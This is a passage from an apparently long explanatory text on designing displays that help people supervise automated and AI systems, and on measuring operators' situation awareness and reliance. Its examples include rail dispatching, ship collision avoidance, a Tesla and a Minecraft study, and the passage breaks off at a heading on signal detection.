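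The low-detail display showed how much weight the automation gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. The high-detail display also showed which vehicle the automation rated better on each, and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered. When the automation overlooked a relevant condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful user could catch the error. Participants completed 50 missions with each display and another 50 in which they could choose the display.

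Participants chose high detail on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time and little clutter. Across both experiments, 33 people never chose it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, people chose it more often for missions they had rated as harder, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more money.

Letting people choose the level of detail did not improve their accuracy over either fixed display. In the first experiment, people accepted correct advice on 91% of missions when they could choose, against 92% with fixed high detail and 88% with fixed low detail. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the automation than they were with fixed low detail. They also reported a higher workload after the missions with a choice, though the second experiment, which measured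 workload after every mission, found no significant difference.

These results do not rule out a benefit from choice. Fixed high detail did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell right advice from wrong in either experiment, although it had in the team's earlier work. If the extra information was of little use here, choosing when to see it would probably not help much. The participants were also novices who were still improving, and experts might choose better. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may have misjudged when they needed help, but they could not tell from the data whether participants chose high detail too rarely.

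With on-demand display, people ask for an item only if they suspect they need it, a weakness that these experiments did not isolate. They may not suspect it when a case looks easy, and the AI can be wrong about such a case. For example, a dispatcher who assumes that the planner receives notice of every closure has no reason to open a panel showing the age of its data. The display should therefore show the conflict with track 2 and the 14:18 deadline for using the siding without waiting for a request. It can show the planner's reasons for preferring track 2 on request, because a dispatcher who wonders about them will know to look.

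## Turning requirements into a display: automated driving and ship navigation

The designer of the dispatcher's screen now knows which items it must show without a request, but the dispatcher could still miss them. The second part of SAOD is a set of design principles meant to prevent this. The 2025 edition of the handbook by Endsley and colleagues contains 60 principles, but a few of them determine most of a display's layout.

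### The principles and the failures they prevent

Control-room screens tend to gain a new window with each new system, and the user has to combine them. Endsley, in *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, criticises this practice and puts organising information around goals first on her list of principles. Suppose the dispatcher's screen has separate windows for the AI's plan, track closures and train positions. To judge the plan, the dispatcher has to remember its route while looking up the closures. Endsley calls this dependence on short-term memory the "requisite memory trap", and it affects people who are interrupted or in a hurry. A screen organised by goal would have a single view for re-planning, with the plan, the closures, the siding option and both deadlines. The closures would also appear in the view for protecting track crews,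 because they matter to that goal too.

The crash of a Boeing 757 into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 illustrates the next three principles. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000), links the crew's loss of awareness to the flight management system, a computer that flies the route the pilots enter. After accepting a late change of runway, the crew entered "R", their chart's label for a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The pilots took more than a minute to notice and spent several minutes trying to find out what had happened. They turned back towards their course while still descending, and then the ground-proximity warning sounded.

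The pilots knew their altitude, but Endsley sees no indication that they knew how close they were to the terrain. Their display clearly showed the aircraft's sideways path, but it did not show the vertical path or the height of the ground. SAOD addresses this problem by presenting level 2 SA directly, so that people do not have to work out what the data mean under pressure. The dispatcher's screen would show "plan uses closed track 2", so the dispatcher would not have to work this out from the times.

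The display should also support projection, which Endsley describes as mentally taxing and difficult for novices. A side view showing that the descent led into the mountain could have warned the Cali crew earlier. The dispatcher's time-distance graph supports projection by extending each train's line into the next half hour.

The crew's display supported one goal, following a route, but did not show that another, staying clear of the ground, had become urgent. Endsley calls an overview of all goals global situation awareness. Without it, people can fall into what she calls attentional tunnelling, concentrating on one problem while a worse one develops. The dispatcher's re-planning view should therefore always show a small summary of the other goals, such as whether every crew is on a closed track.

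The display was only one of several causes of the Cali crash. Endsley also mentions the crew's trust in the automation, the many steps needed to reprogram a route, and names that differed between the charts and the database. The crash is an example of what the principles are meant to prevent, but it does not prove that a better display would have saved the aircraft.

People can miss an item even when it is on the screen. In Endsley's figures for pilots and air traffic controllers, failure to look at available data accounted for about half of level 1 errors and was the largest single cause of all SA errors, at 30%. Designers can draw attention with colour, size, movement or sound, but these work only by contrast. If the dispatcher's screen flashes red for every late train, the closure conflict will not stand out. Endsley recommends making the cues that identify the type of situation the most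 salient. The closure is such a cue because it changes a choice between two workable plans into a situation where only one is possible. Designers have another reason for restraint because, as a National Academies report on equipment for infantry soldiers points out, attention is limited, so better awareness of some things can mean worse awareness of others.

For automated systems, Endsley also wants the current mode and the boundary conditions, the limits within which the automation works properly, to be easy to notice. Hidden modes lead people to give the right command to the wrong function. When an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, the pilots may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. Hidden limits lead people to rely on a system in conditions it cannot handle. The dispatcher's display should therefore prominently show the AI's mode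 and the gaps in its data feed. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, leaves open whether the supervisor should detect that a system has crossed a limit or the system should report it.

Endsley's principles also cover handovers, both when a person switches the automation on and when it unexpectedly gives control back. Someone who receives control without understanding the situation may act too late or undo something that was working. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, examined 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by human controllers were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. If the dispatcher's AI stopped working, the screen would need to show which routes the AI had set, which drivers had received instructions,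 and which train would need a decision next.

### Drawing uncertainty

A display can show uncertainty as a number, a category such as "high", a range, a shape that blurs or widens, or a list of alternatives. The best form depends on what the person has to decide.

Suppose an autonomous ship predicts that it will pass another vessel at a distance of 0.8 nautical miles, and that the smallest acceptable distance is 0.5. A supervisor who sees only "90% confident" cannot tell whether the ships could come too close. If the display gives a range of 0.6 to 1.0 miles instead, the supervisor can see that the pass is acceptable, whereas 0.4 to 1.2 would show that it may not be. The designer could also draw the other vessel's possible positions on a radar screen as an area that widens with time, so that the supervisor can see whether the ship's own track runs into it.

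Classification needs a different form. If the system labels a vessel approaching from the left "fishing boat, 80%", the supervisor needs to know what else it might be. Under the international collision regulations, the autonomous ship would have to keep clear of a boat engaged in fishing, but an ordinary motor vessel crossing from the left would normally have to keep clear of the autonomous ship. The display should therefore name the motor vessel as the alternative. If the alternative were a sailing boat, the display could leave it out, because the autonomous ship would normally have to give way in either case.

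The experimental results are less encouraging than this reasoning. In *When Transparency Fails*, participants steered a simulated ship with help from a decision aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. Some recommendations came with a single confidence measure tied to how difficult the situation was. Following the aid led to safer passing distances, but the confidence measure did not make people follow it more often overall or manoeuvre more safely. People might have followed the aid more in easy cases and less in hard ones, leaving the overall rate unchanged, but that should have improved safety.

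A possible reason, based on the value of information, is that a confidence measure can do little to improve decisions when an aid is nearly always right. Showing confidence did not help in the experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft either. Neither result is evidence against showing a range or a widening area, which shows the supervisor what could go wrong and where.

### Endsley's assessment of a Tesla

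Endsley also applied SAOD to a car. She drove a Tesla Model S for six months, recording her own SA and her problems with the automated functions, and published the results in 2017. In 2018 she assessed the car against SAOD's automation principles, and the Tesla example in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* appeared in 2023. Her findings from the drive describe an earlier version of the car, because Tesla has since changed its software many times and added Full Self-Driving, which also steers on city streets.

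Under the automation principles, the display should present the required information clearly and make the automation's state, modes and limits easy to notice. It should help the driver switch the automation on, and take over when it unexpectedly disengages. The driver should also be able to tell what the car is doing, why, and what it will do next.

The Model S of that period showed drivers some of what the car perceived. Its instrument panel displayed the lane lines and vehicles the car had detected, so a driver could compare them with the road. If a lorry was visible through the windscreen but missing from the panel, the driver had reason to doubt that the car would brake for it.

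Endsley reported mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. One possible source of confusion was that turning the steering wheel switched off automatic steering but left the cruise control on. A driver who thought everything was off would expect the car to slow down with nobody pressing the accelerator, but it would hold its speed. Endsley also had trouble forming an accurate mental model of the system, found the driver training inadequate and noticed that the automation made distraction more likely. A display can only partly solve these problems.

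Endsley observed that the automation had also changed the work of driving by replacing continuous control with a series of separate commands and requiring more complex decisions. For example, the driver must decide whether the automation can cope with the next stretch of road. A designer who copied the information requirements of ordinary driving would leave out what the driver needs for this decision, because drivers of ordinary cars never have to make it.

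Endsley used these problems to derive guidelines for driver interfaces and recommendations for improving drivers' SA. In the steering example, a display that followed SAOD's principles would have separate indicators for steering and speed control, both readable at a glance, and a distinct signal for when one switches off and the other stays on. It would also warn the driver before the car reaches conditions it handles badly, such as worn lane markings, and show a lane change before it begins.

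The assessment is better evidence of faults than of how to fix them. One attentive driver can discover that two modes interact confusingly. But Endsley invented the method she used and knew what to look for, so her experience cannot show how often ordinary drivers get confused. She also rated her own SA, which people generally judge poorly. Only a test with other drivers could show that they do better with a display built on her recommendations.

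A more recent experiment supports one feature of the old panel. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) examined how drivers respond when an automated car shares its awareness of the situation with them in complex city traffic. Drivers chose to switch off the automation less often, and they were no slower to take over. Fewer interventions are an improvement if the car could have handled those situations itself, but would mean more over-reliance if it could not.

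The distinction matters most in what *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls silent failures, where the car misreads the scene, continues driving and never asks the driver to take over. An alarm cannot help, because the car has not detected a problem. The driver can notice the error only by comparing the car's interpretation of the scene with the road, so the display has to show that interpretation continuously.

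### From navigators' goals to display layers

Koen van de Merwe of the Norwegian classification society DNV and colleagues took a design for autonomous ships from analysis to experiment. On a conventional ship, navigators use radar and other instruments to judge the risk of collision, then manoeuvre according to the collision regulations. On an autonomous ship, software would do this while a supervisor, probably on shore, watched and took over if necessary.

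The job of supervising an automated collision avoidance system hardly existed yet, so the analysts started with how navigators avoid collisions now. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, they carried out a goal-directed task analysis based on the regulations and on observations and interviews with 11 navigators. They then worked out what would change for someone supervising the system, and experts checked the results in workshops. The main conclusion was that the supervisor needs to see how the system processes information, because its decisions make little sense otherwise.

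The analysis produced a list of requirements but no layout. To group them, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, used a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had published in 2000. It divides information processing into four stages, and designers had mainly used it to decide which stages to automate. Van de Merwe and colleagues used it to decide what an automated system should disclose:

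| Stage | What the system produces | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A set of detected objects | A marker and first classification for every vessel; the status of the sensors |
| Analysis | A picture of the risks | Which vessels matter and why; where the ship has room to manoeuvre; the factors behind its choice of safe speed |
| Planning | A decision | The planned track; whether the ship will give way; its current and next actions |
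| Action | The manoeuvre itself | No separate layer, because the system only carries out its decision |

The model does not determine which stage the supervisor should see first. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then how it reached its decision. They therefore started with planning and worked backwards, adding analysis and then detection.

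One concept drawing shows the radar screen of a ship meeting another head-on. With only the planning layer on, the screen shows the ship's intended track for the next three six-minute steps, the letters "GW" for "give way", and an upcoming 12-degree turn to starboard. The analysis layer colours the other ship red because the two are on a collision course, and a third vessel orange because the system has to take it into account during the turn. Labels give the type of vessel and encounter, and an indicator around the ship shows where it can manoeuvre within the next six minutes. The detection layer puts a green circle around every vessel the system has identified.

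Showing the decision first saves the supervisor time when the system is right, but it may hide the most dangerous kind of error, a silent failure. Suppose the radar shows a small boat that the software has failed to identify. The first two layers leave it unmarked, just as they do a vessel that the system has identified and classified as irrelevant. The supervisor can tell the two apart only when the detection layer is on, because the missed boat has no circle. The designer could keep the circles on at all times, in a faint colour, and add the other sensor details on request.

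The researchers refined the drawings in several rounds. For the final check, two navigators thought aloud while looking at five traffic situations. They had to describe how they believed the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. This is a sensible test of a transparent display because a good navigator can often work out a safe manoeuvre without understanding the system.

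A navigator with five years' experience created 70 traffic situations in a simulator, varying the type of encounter, the duty to give way, the amount of traffic, the presence of land and the room to manoeuvre. Two other navigators then spent a day and a half rating each situation's realism, complexity and likelihood and identifying the type of encounter. To keep the set manageable, the researchers allowed only one collision risk at a time and left out bad weather and technical failures.

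### The experiment with 34 navigators

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of a collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

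Greater transparency improved the navigators' SA and did not increase their mental workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Taking longer may help explain why workload did not rise, since people who have enough time can read more without working harder. A supervisor who can see 18 minutes of planned track may have that time, but a driver with a few seconds to react does not. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about using such displays where time is critical.

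Complex traffic lowered SA, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency. The exception was Level 2 SA: with more transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. This is the most useful result for a designer, because complex traffic is where a supervisor is most likely to have to judge the system. Part of the benefit is to be expected, though, because a display that shows the system's reasoning directly helps people answer questions about it.

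The experiment tested whether navigators understood the system, but not whether they would have stopped it from making a mistake. To do that, they would also need a means of control, as van de Merwe points out, and enough time for the ship to respond.

Another study of ship displays, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), had more mixed results. Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 SA, which fits van de Merwe and colleagues' decision to start with the planned track. But the added layers did not improve SA at every level, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. Seeing a complete and convincing plan may lead people to watch it unfold without questioning whether it is right.

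### What the analysis left to the designer

In both cases, the analysis determined much of what the display had to show. A display that hid whether the car was controlling its own speed, or which vessel the ship was trying to avoid, would fail a requirement however well it was drawn. The designers could also use the analysis to find omissions by checking the screen against each requirement.

Van de Merwe and colleagues write that their task analysis identified the information to make available but not which of it to show, how much, or when. They still had to choose the order of the layers, the colours, the abbreviations and the length of the planned track. The stage model helped them group the information, but a designer who followed SAOD's principles more literally might have grouped it by the navigator's goals, such as keeping clear of other vessels and holding to the route. Endsley's principles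 leave car designers similar freedom. They require the mode to be salient, which a designer could achieve with a larger icon, a coloured border, a sound or a change in the whole panel.

Some of these choices can matter as much as the content, and an experiment that varies only the amount of information cannot resolve them. The order of the layers in the ship's display would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could remove one vessel from the system's picture, leave its echo on the radar, and compare how many navigators notice the omission when the display starts with the plan and when it starts with what the system has detected.

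## Measuring whether a display gives people situation awareness

The third part of SAOD tests whether dispatchers take in the information on a finished screen, which a designer can't learn by checking the screen against the list of information requirements. People judge their own awareness poorly, so testers using Endsley's SAGAT technique ask them about the situation itself and mark the answers right or wrong.

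### How SAGAT works

The researcher first turns information requirements into questions, called queries. Because the requirements don't refer to a specific technology, the queries don't have to either, so the researcher can use the same set to compare two different displays. "Is the closure icon red?" would be a bad query because it makes no sense for a display without icons.

Participants then do their job in a simulator. At a moment they cannot predict, the simulation freezes and every screen goes blank. They answer queries, then the screens come back and they resume work. The researcher scores each answer against the simulator's record of that moment or, if the answer takes judgement, against the answers of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

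*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, gathers the recommended settings:

- three to five practice trials before the test
- no freeze in the first three minutes, then three to six minutes between freezes
- at least two or three freezes per scenario, at random times, each lasting two minutes or less
- about 10 to 15 queries per freeze, covering all three SA levels
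- a separate score for each level

Suppose the simulation freezes at 14:15, a minute after the AI proposes sending the passenger train over track 2. Three of the queries might concern the AI:

| SA level | Query and choices | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: perceiving | How old are the data behind the AI's plan? (under 5 minutes, 5 to 9, 10 to 14, 15 or more) | 10 to 14 minutes, because the data date from 14:03 |
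| 2: understanding | Which closed tracks does the plan use? (none, track 1, track 2, both) | Track 2 |
| 3: projecting | What will the AI do at 14:25 if you have not answered? (set the route, withdraw the plan, extend the deadline, propose the siding) | Withdraw the plan |

The answer to the third query depends on how the planner works. This planner withdraws any plan that nobody accepts in time, which the researcher can confirm by running a copy of the simulation forward to 14:25 with no input from the dispatcher.

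The other queries should cover trains, tracks and crews. If every query were about the AI, participants would soon learn to watch the AI more closely than they would at work. The researcher would also miss a serious side effect if the display taught dispatchers more about the AI but made them lose track of a crew, as can happen.

### Reading the pattern of scores

The invented scores below show how well dispatchers might answer the three queries with each of four versions of the display. Guessing would give 25%, so a score of 30% suggests that hardly anyone knew the answer.

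| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 30% | Dispatchers did not notice the age of the data and could not work out the rest |
| 90% | 35% | 30% | They noticed the age but did not connect it with the closure, so the display should state the conflict |
| 90% | 85% | 30% | They understood what was wrong with the plan but not what the AI would do next, so the display should show its next action |
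| 30% | 85% | 85% | Possibly no fault: a warning that the plan used a closed track made the age of the data unimportant |

The third and fourth versions average 68% and 67%, but one needs a repair and the other may not, so researchers should not add the levels together.

The researcher still needs to check each explanation. In the first version, the age of the data may have been missing from the screen or too faint, or dispatchers may have read it and forgotten it. Eye tracking can show whether they looked at it, but not whether they understood it. A poorly written query can also cause a low score. If experts who have all the facts disagree about the answer, the researcher should rewrite the query.

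### SPAM and SART

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The researcher asks one question at a time, and the participant can put off answering until a convenient moment. Because the answer is often on the screen, the researcher records how long people take as well as whether they are right. A dispatcher who answers "track 2" in two seconds either knew the answer or knew where to look, while one who needs fifteen seconds had to search. SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find a fact, which SAGAT does not.

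The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves after the task. It suits almost any job without new questions, and it needs no freezes. In its short form, people rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood what was going on. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

This formula helps explain why SART and SAGAT can give conflicting results for the same display. Suppose display A shows only the AI's plan. The dispatcher thinks everything is fine and rates understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 4, for a score of 8. Display B adds a warning that the plan uses a closed track. The dispatcher now has to find another plan within minutes, and rates understanding 5, demand 6 and supply 5, for a score of 4. Display A gets the higher SART score, even though only the dispatcher with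 display B could answer the level 2 query.

In a 2020 review, Endsley found that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM reported no significant correlation, although a few found a moderate one. Her explanation is that self-ratings mostly reflect workload and people's confidence in their own awareness. A study described in *Measuring Situation Awareness* supports the point about confidence. It asked people factual questions and how sure they were of each answer, and those with higher SART scores were surer but got fewer answers right. Ratings given after the task can also depend on how it turned out, since people who succeeded tend to think they were well informed.

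SART and SAGAT may agree when workload is the main difference between two conditions. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their SA fell by about 20% as workload rose. A display that overloads people could therefore score badly on both measures. The measures are more likely to disagree about a display that demands little of people because it hides a problem.

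Self-ratings are still worth collecting as a measure of confidence, because a dispatcher who is wrong but certain probably won't check the plan, whereas an unsure one might.

### How well the measures perform

Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in a 2021 meta-analysis. One test was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between a good display and a poor one. SAGAT detected the predicted difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and SPAM did in 64%. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate scores by level or query, 94% detected it.

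SPAM also harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found either effect for SAGAT. SPAM scores tended to vary with workload, perhaps because busy people take longer to answer any question.

The gap in sensitivity may be smaller than it looks. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that Endsley's method gave a study the top score if any of its results was significant, however many it tested. They examined this mainly for correlations between SA and performance. With a typical sample of 24 people and a moderate true effect, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance, while three tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one significant result. They expect sensitivity scores to have a similar flaw but did not work it out in detail. If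 they are right, part of SAGAT's lead may come from the number of queries and levels it lets researchers test. Scoring by level or query was also one of the conditions for "as intended", so the rise to 94% may have the same cause.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* reviews 38 tools, drawing on at least 477 primary studies. It concludes that SAGAT has the strongest evidence of validity and recommends it as current best practice. But the review took all of that evidence from two meta-analyses by Endsley, who invented SAGAT. The meta-analyses cover more than 200 studies from many research groups, which reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it. There is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, a common index of consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low values are partly expected because a person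 can know about closures but not about delays.

Published studies may also use better queries than a company would when testing its own product, so their results may overstate how well the technique would work for the company. The reviewers ask researchers to publish their queries, and the researchers in the following experiment did.

### An experiment with explanations in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used SAGAT-style questions to test whether explaining an AI's decisions raises SA. A person and a robot worked together on an 89-piece house in the computer game Minecraft. The robot could chop wood, mine stone and make tools, but only the person could build. The robot guessed what the person was doing and chose its next action with a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ended in one of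 four actions. The tree changed as the house progressed.

The researchers compared three displays, all of which showed the game from the robot's point of view. The first had no explanation. The second added a status line, a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood". The third showed the whole decision tree with the current path highlighted.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the game stopped for three multiple-choice questions at each SA level. Some examples, slightly shortened, are:

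- Level 1: What is the robot currently doing?
- Level 2: Does the robot use the amount of wood in the chest when it makes a decision?
- Level 3: If the human repeats the current action, what will the robot do next?

Explanations made no significant difference at level 1, presumably because people could already see what the robot was doing. At level 2, both explanations improved scores, the tree more than the status line. At level 3, only the tree significantly improved scores compared with no explanation.

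These results show that people can read a decision tree and remember its contents. They are weaker evidence that the tree improved people's grasp of the situation as a whole, because the level 2 questions were about which facts the robot used, and the tree displayed those facts. Participants could also prepare for the stops, which came at regular intervals, and they were not busy playing.

The second study put people to work. Thirty players with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house once with each display, and the researchers timed them. From how fast each person had built the house alone, the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices. The two groups responded differently:

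| Display | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Status line | Faster than with no explanation | Slower with explanations than without |
| Decision tree | Slower than with the status line, and no better than with no explanation | Slower with explanations than without |

Half of the players also saw how the robot was interpreting their actions. Experts who saw this took longer than experts who did not, but it made no significant difference for novices.

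Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts had to attend to the explanations but gained little from them, because they could already anticipate a robot designed to be helpful. This is plausible, but players' workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays. The groups were also small, and the researchers formed them after seeing how fast people played. The second study did not measure SA, so we can't tell whether the experts became more aware and still built more slowly, or never took in the explanations.

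The researchers took the two measurements separately because they thought freezes would disrupt a timed task too much. Given Endsley's 11 studies, they might have risked a few freezes and learned whether players who knew more about the robot also built faster.

Players as a whole rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. But the tree made neither group faster, so these opinions would have misled a designer who relied on them.

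### Disturbance and memory

Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that stopping a simulation to ask questions may change the awareness the researcher wants to measure. A question about closures can remind a dispatcher of something half forgotten, or suggest that closures are about to matter. Endsley's 11 studies examined whether these freezes harm performance or raise workload, but they do not show that awareness stays the same. Bakdash and colleagues also object that she treated non-significant results as proof of no effect, when small studies cannot prove that.

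A researcher can reduce the problem by drawing queries at random from a large set, so that people can't predict the next question from earlier ones. Comparing answers from the first freeze with later ones would show whether people have started to prepare for the questions. Including some runs without freezes would reveal any large effect the freezes have on performance. These methods don't work on a working railway, because nobody can stop the trains. A colleague could instead ask the dispatcher SPAM-style questions over the phone as part of normal conversation, though even that takes some of the dispatcher's attention.

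The second complaint is that blanking the screen makes SAGAT a memory test. Endsley's meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. This is evidence against the idea that SAGAT merely measures how good people's memories are, but it doesn't show that SAGAT is a fair test of every display. Suppose one screen permanently shows the 14:18 deadline for using the siding, while another shows it once and removes it. Dispatchers with the second screen have to memorise the time, so they may score higher on SAGAT even though the first screen is better to work with. The first screen would do better under SPAM, where dispatchers can quickly glance at the deadline to answer.

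The same doubt applies to the low SAGAT scores of experienced train traffic controllers. Wickens, who supports the concept of SA, also thinks the difference between working memory and long-term memory deserves more attention, and in *Situation Awareness* (Wickens, 2015) he relates it to how fast the information changes. The practical course for a designer is to ask about meaning more often than about exact values, and to add SPAM when a display is meant to spare people from remembering things.

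### Whose awareness is it?

Some critics argue that SA emerges from people, tools and displays working together, rather than being something in one person's head. They call this distributed SA. In the dispatcher's case, the inspector knows about the broken rail, the log records the time of the closure and the planner holds the timetable. Testing the dispatcher alone could miss the failed connection between the log and the planner.

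In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that such critics have misunderstood her model. She regards a log or a display as a source of SA but doesn't think an object can be aware of anything. The dispute is partly about the word "awareness", because both sides agree that information about the closure has to reach whoever or whatever will act on it.

Researchers still differ in what they measure. Supporters of distributed SA have drawn networks showing what knowledge people and equipment hold and how it connects. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that such work has mostly modelled the awareness of whole systems, and that few tools exist for measuring it. SAGAT is therefore easier to use for comparing two screens. In this case, the designer can cover the gap in measuring the whole system with a simple test, by entering a closure and checking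 whether it reaches the planner's data.

The critics also warn that operators can be blamed unfairly when investigators write after an accident that an operator "lost situation awareness", as if that explained the error. The explanation is circular if the error is the only evidence for the loss. SAGAT avoids this problem because it scores people's answers separately from their later actions. It can also show that most people miss the same fact on the same screen, which is a reason to change the screen rather than discipline the operator.

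### From awareness to performance

Wickens distinguishes situation awareness from decision and action because people can understand a situation and still choose badly, or choose well and lack the means to act. Designers need to know how much better people perform when they are more aware, and the early estimates were too high.

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis averaged only the correlations between situation awareness (SA) and performance that were statistically significant or nearly so. Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of its 46 papers and found 241 correlations, of which this rule excluded 124. The average was 0.46 with the rule and 0.29 without it. Endsley selected correlations because not every kind of SA matters to every measure of performance. But researchers have to decide which pairs matter before they see the results, or they can leave failed predictions out of the evidence.

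A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between SA and performance, so differences in SA account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, also reported a moderate positive association. The relationship may not be linear. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found a curved relationship between the accuracy of a team's SA and its performance.

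Bakdash concludes that raising SA may not meaningfully improve performance, and suggests that the main theories of SA may need revision. The averages support the first point, so nobody should assume that a display with better SAGAT scores will produce better work. They are weaker evidence about whether knowing a particular fact at a particular moment affects a decision. Knowing the position of every train may hardly affect whether a dispatcher accepts the 14:14 plan, but knowing that the plan uses a closed track should affect it a great deal. A researcher could state that prediction in advance and test it using only that query and that decision.

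Such a test needs a scenario in which the plan is wrong. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends evaluating new cockpit technology in realistic scenarios that include hard and unusual cases, using several complementary measures. For the dispatcher's display, those measures would be SAGAT queries, a workload rating and a record of which plans dispatchers accept. If dispatchers know that the plan uses a closed track and accept it anyway, making the warning larger will not help. They may lack a way to reject the plan in time, or believe that the AI has information they don't.

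## Measuring whether people rely on the AI appropriately

SAGAT tests what dispatchers know. To test their reliance, a researcher has to record what they do with the AI's output when it is right and when it is wrong. Many studies have measured something easier, such as how much people say they trust the AI or how many of their final decisions are correct.

### Trust ratings and accuracy

People who say they trust an automated system more do not necessarily depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the research and found that the correlation between the two across people was quite low on average. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tested an aid for identifying colours. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for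 the other. People's use of the aid followed these changes, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found an overall correlation of 0.43 between trusting the AI and following its advice. But when participants were grouped by the kind of explanation they saw, if any, the correlation was negative in every group, though not significantly in one. A designer who used trust ratings to choose between displays could easily choose the wrong one.

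The accuracy of final decisions is more relevant but doesn't show which errors people make. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Some also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither count shows whether the AI was right.

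### The four outcomes

Suppose dispatchers judge 100 of the AI's plans, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The researcher tests two displays, A and B, with these invented results:

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Appropriate: 76 with A, 68 with B | Over-reliance: 12 with A, 4 with B |
| Person rejects | Under-reliance: 4 with A, 12 with B | Appropriate: 8 with A, 16 with B |

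People make 84 correct decisions with either display. If the test had included only right plans, A would have looked better, because people accept 95% of those with A and 85% with B. A dispatcher who accepted every plan without reading it would have scored 100%. Testing wrong plans as well shows that people accept 60% of them with A and 20% with B.

Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose accepting a wrong plan delays trains by 100 minutes, while rejecting a right one takes 10 minutes of needless re-planning. The errors with A then add up to 12 × 100 + 4 × 10 = 1,240 minutes, and those with B to 4 × 100 + 12 × 10 = 520. But if the AI only suggests platforms, and accepting a wrong suggestion causes a 2-minute delay while rejecting a right one still takes 10 minutes, the totals are 64 minutes for A and 128 for B. A produces eight more over-reliance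 errors and eight fewer under-reliance errors than B, so B is better whenever accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Researchers who report acceptance of correct advice and rejection of incorrect advice separately can still misread the results. In the experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of incorrect advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people recognise good advice, because the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. People may have become slightly more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct.

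The table also assumes that each output is clearly right or wrong and that people accept or reject it whole. A dispatcher who accepts a plan but changes one platform fits neither row.

### Signal detection

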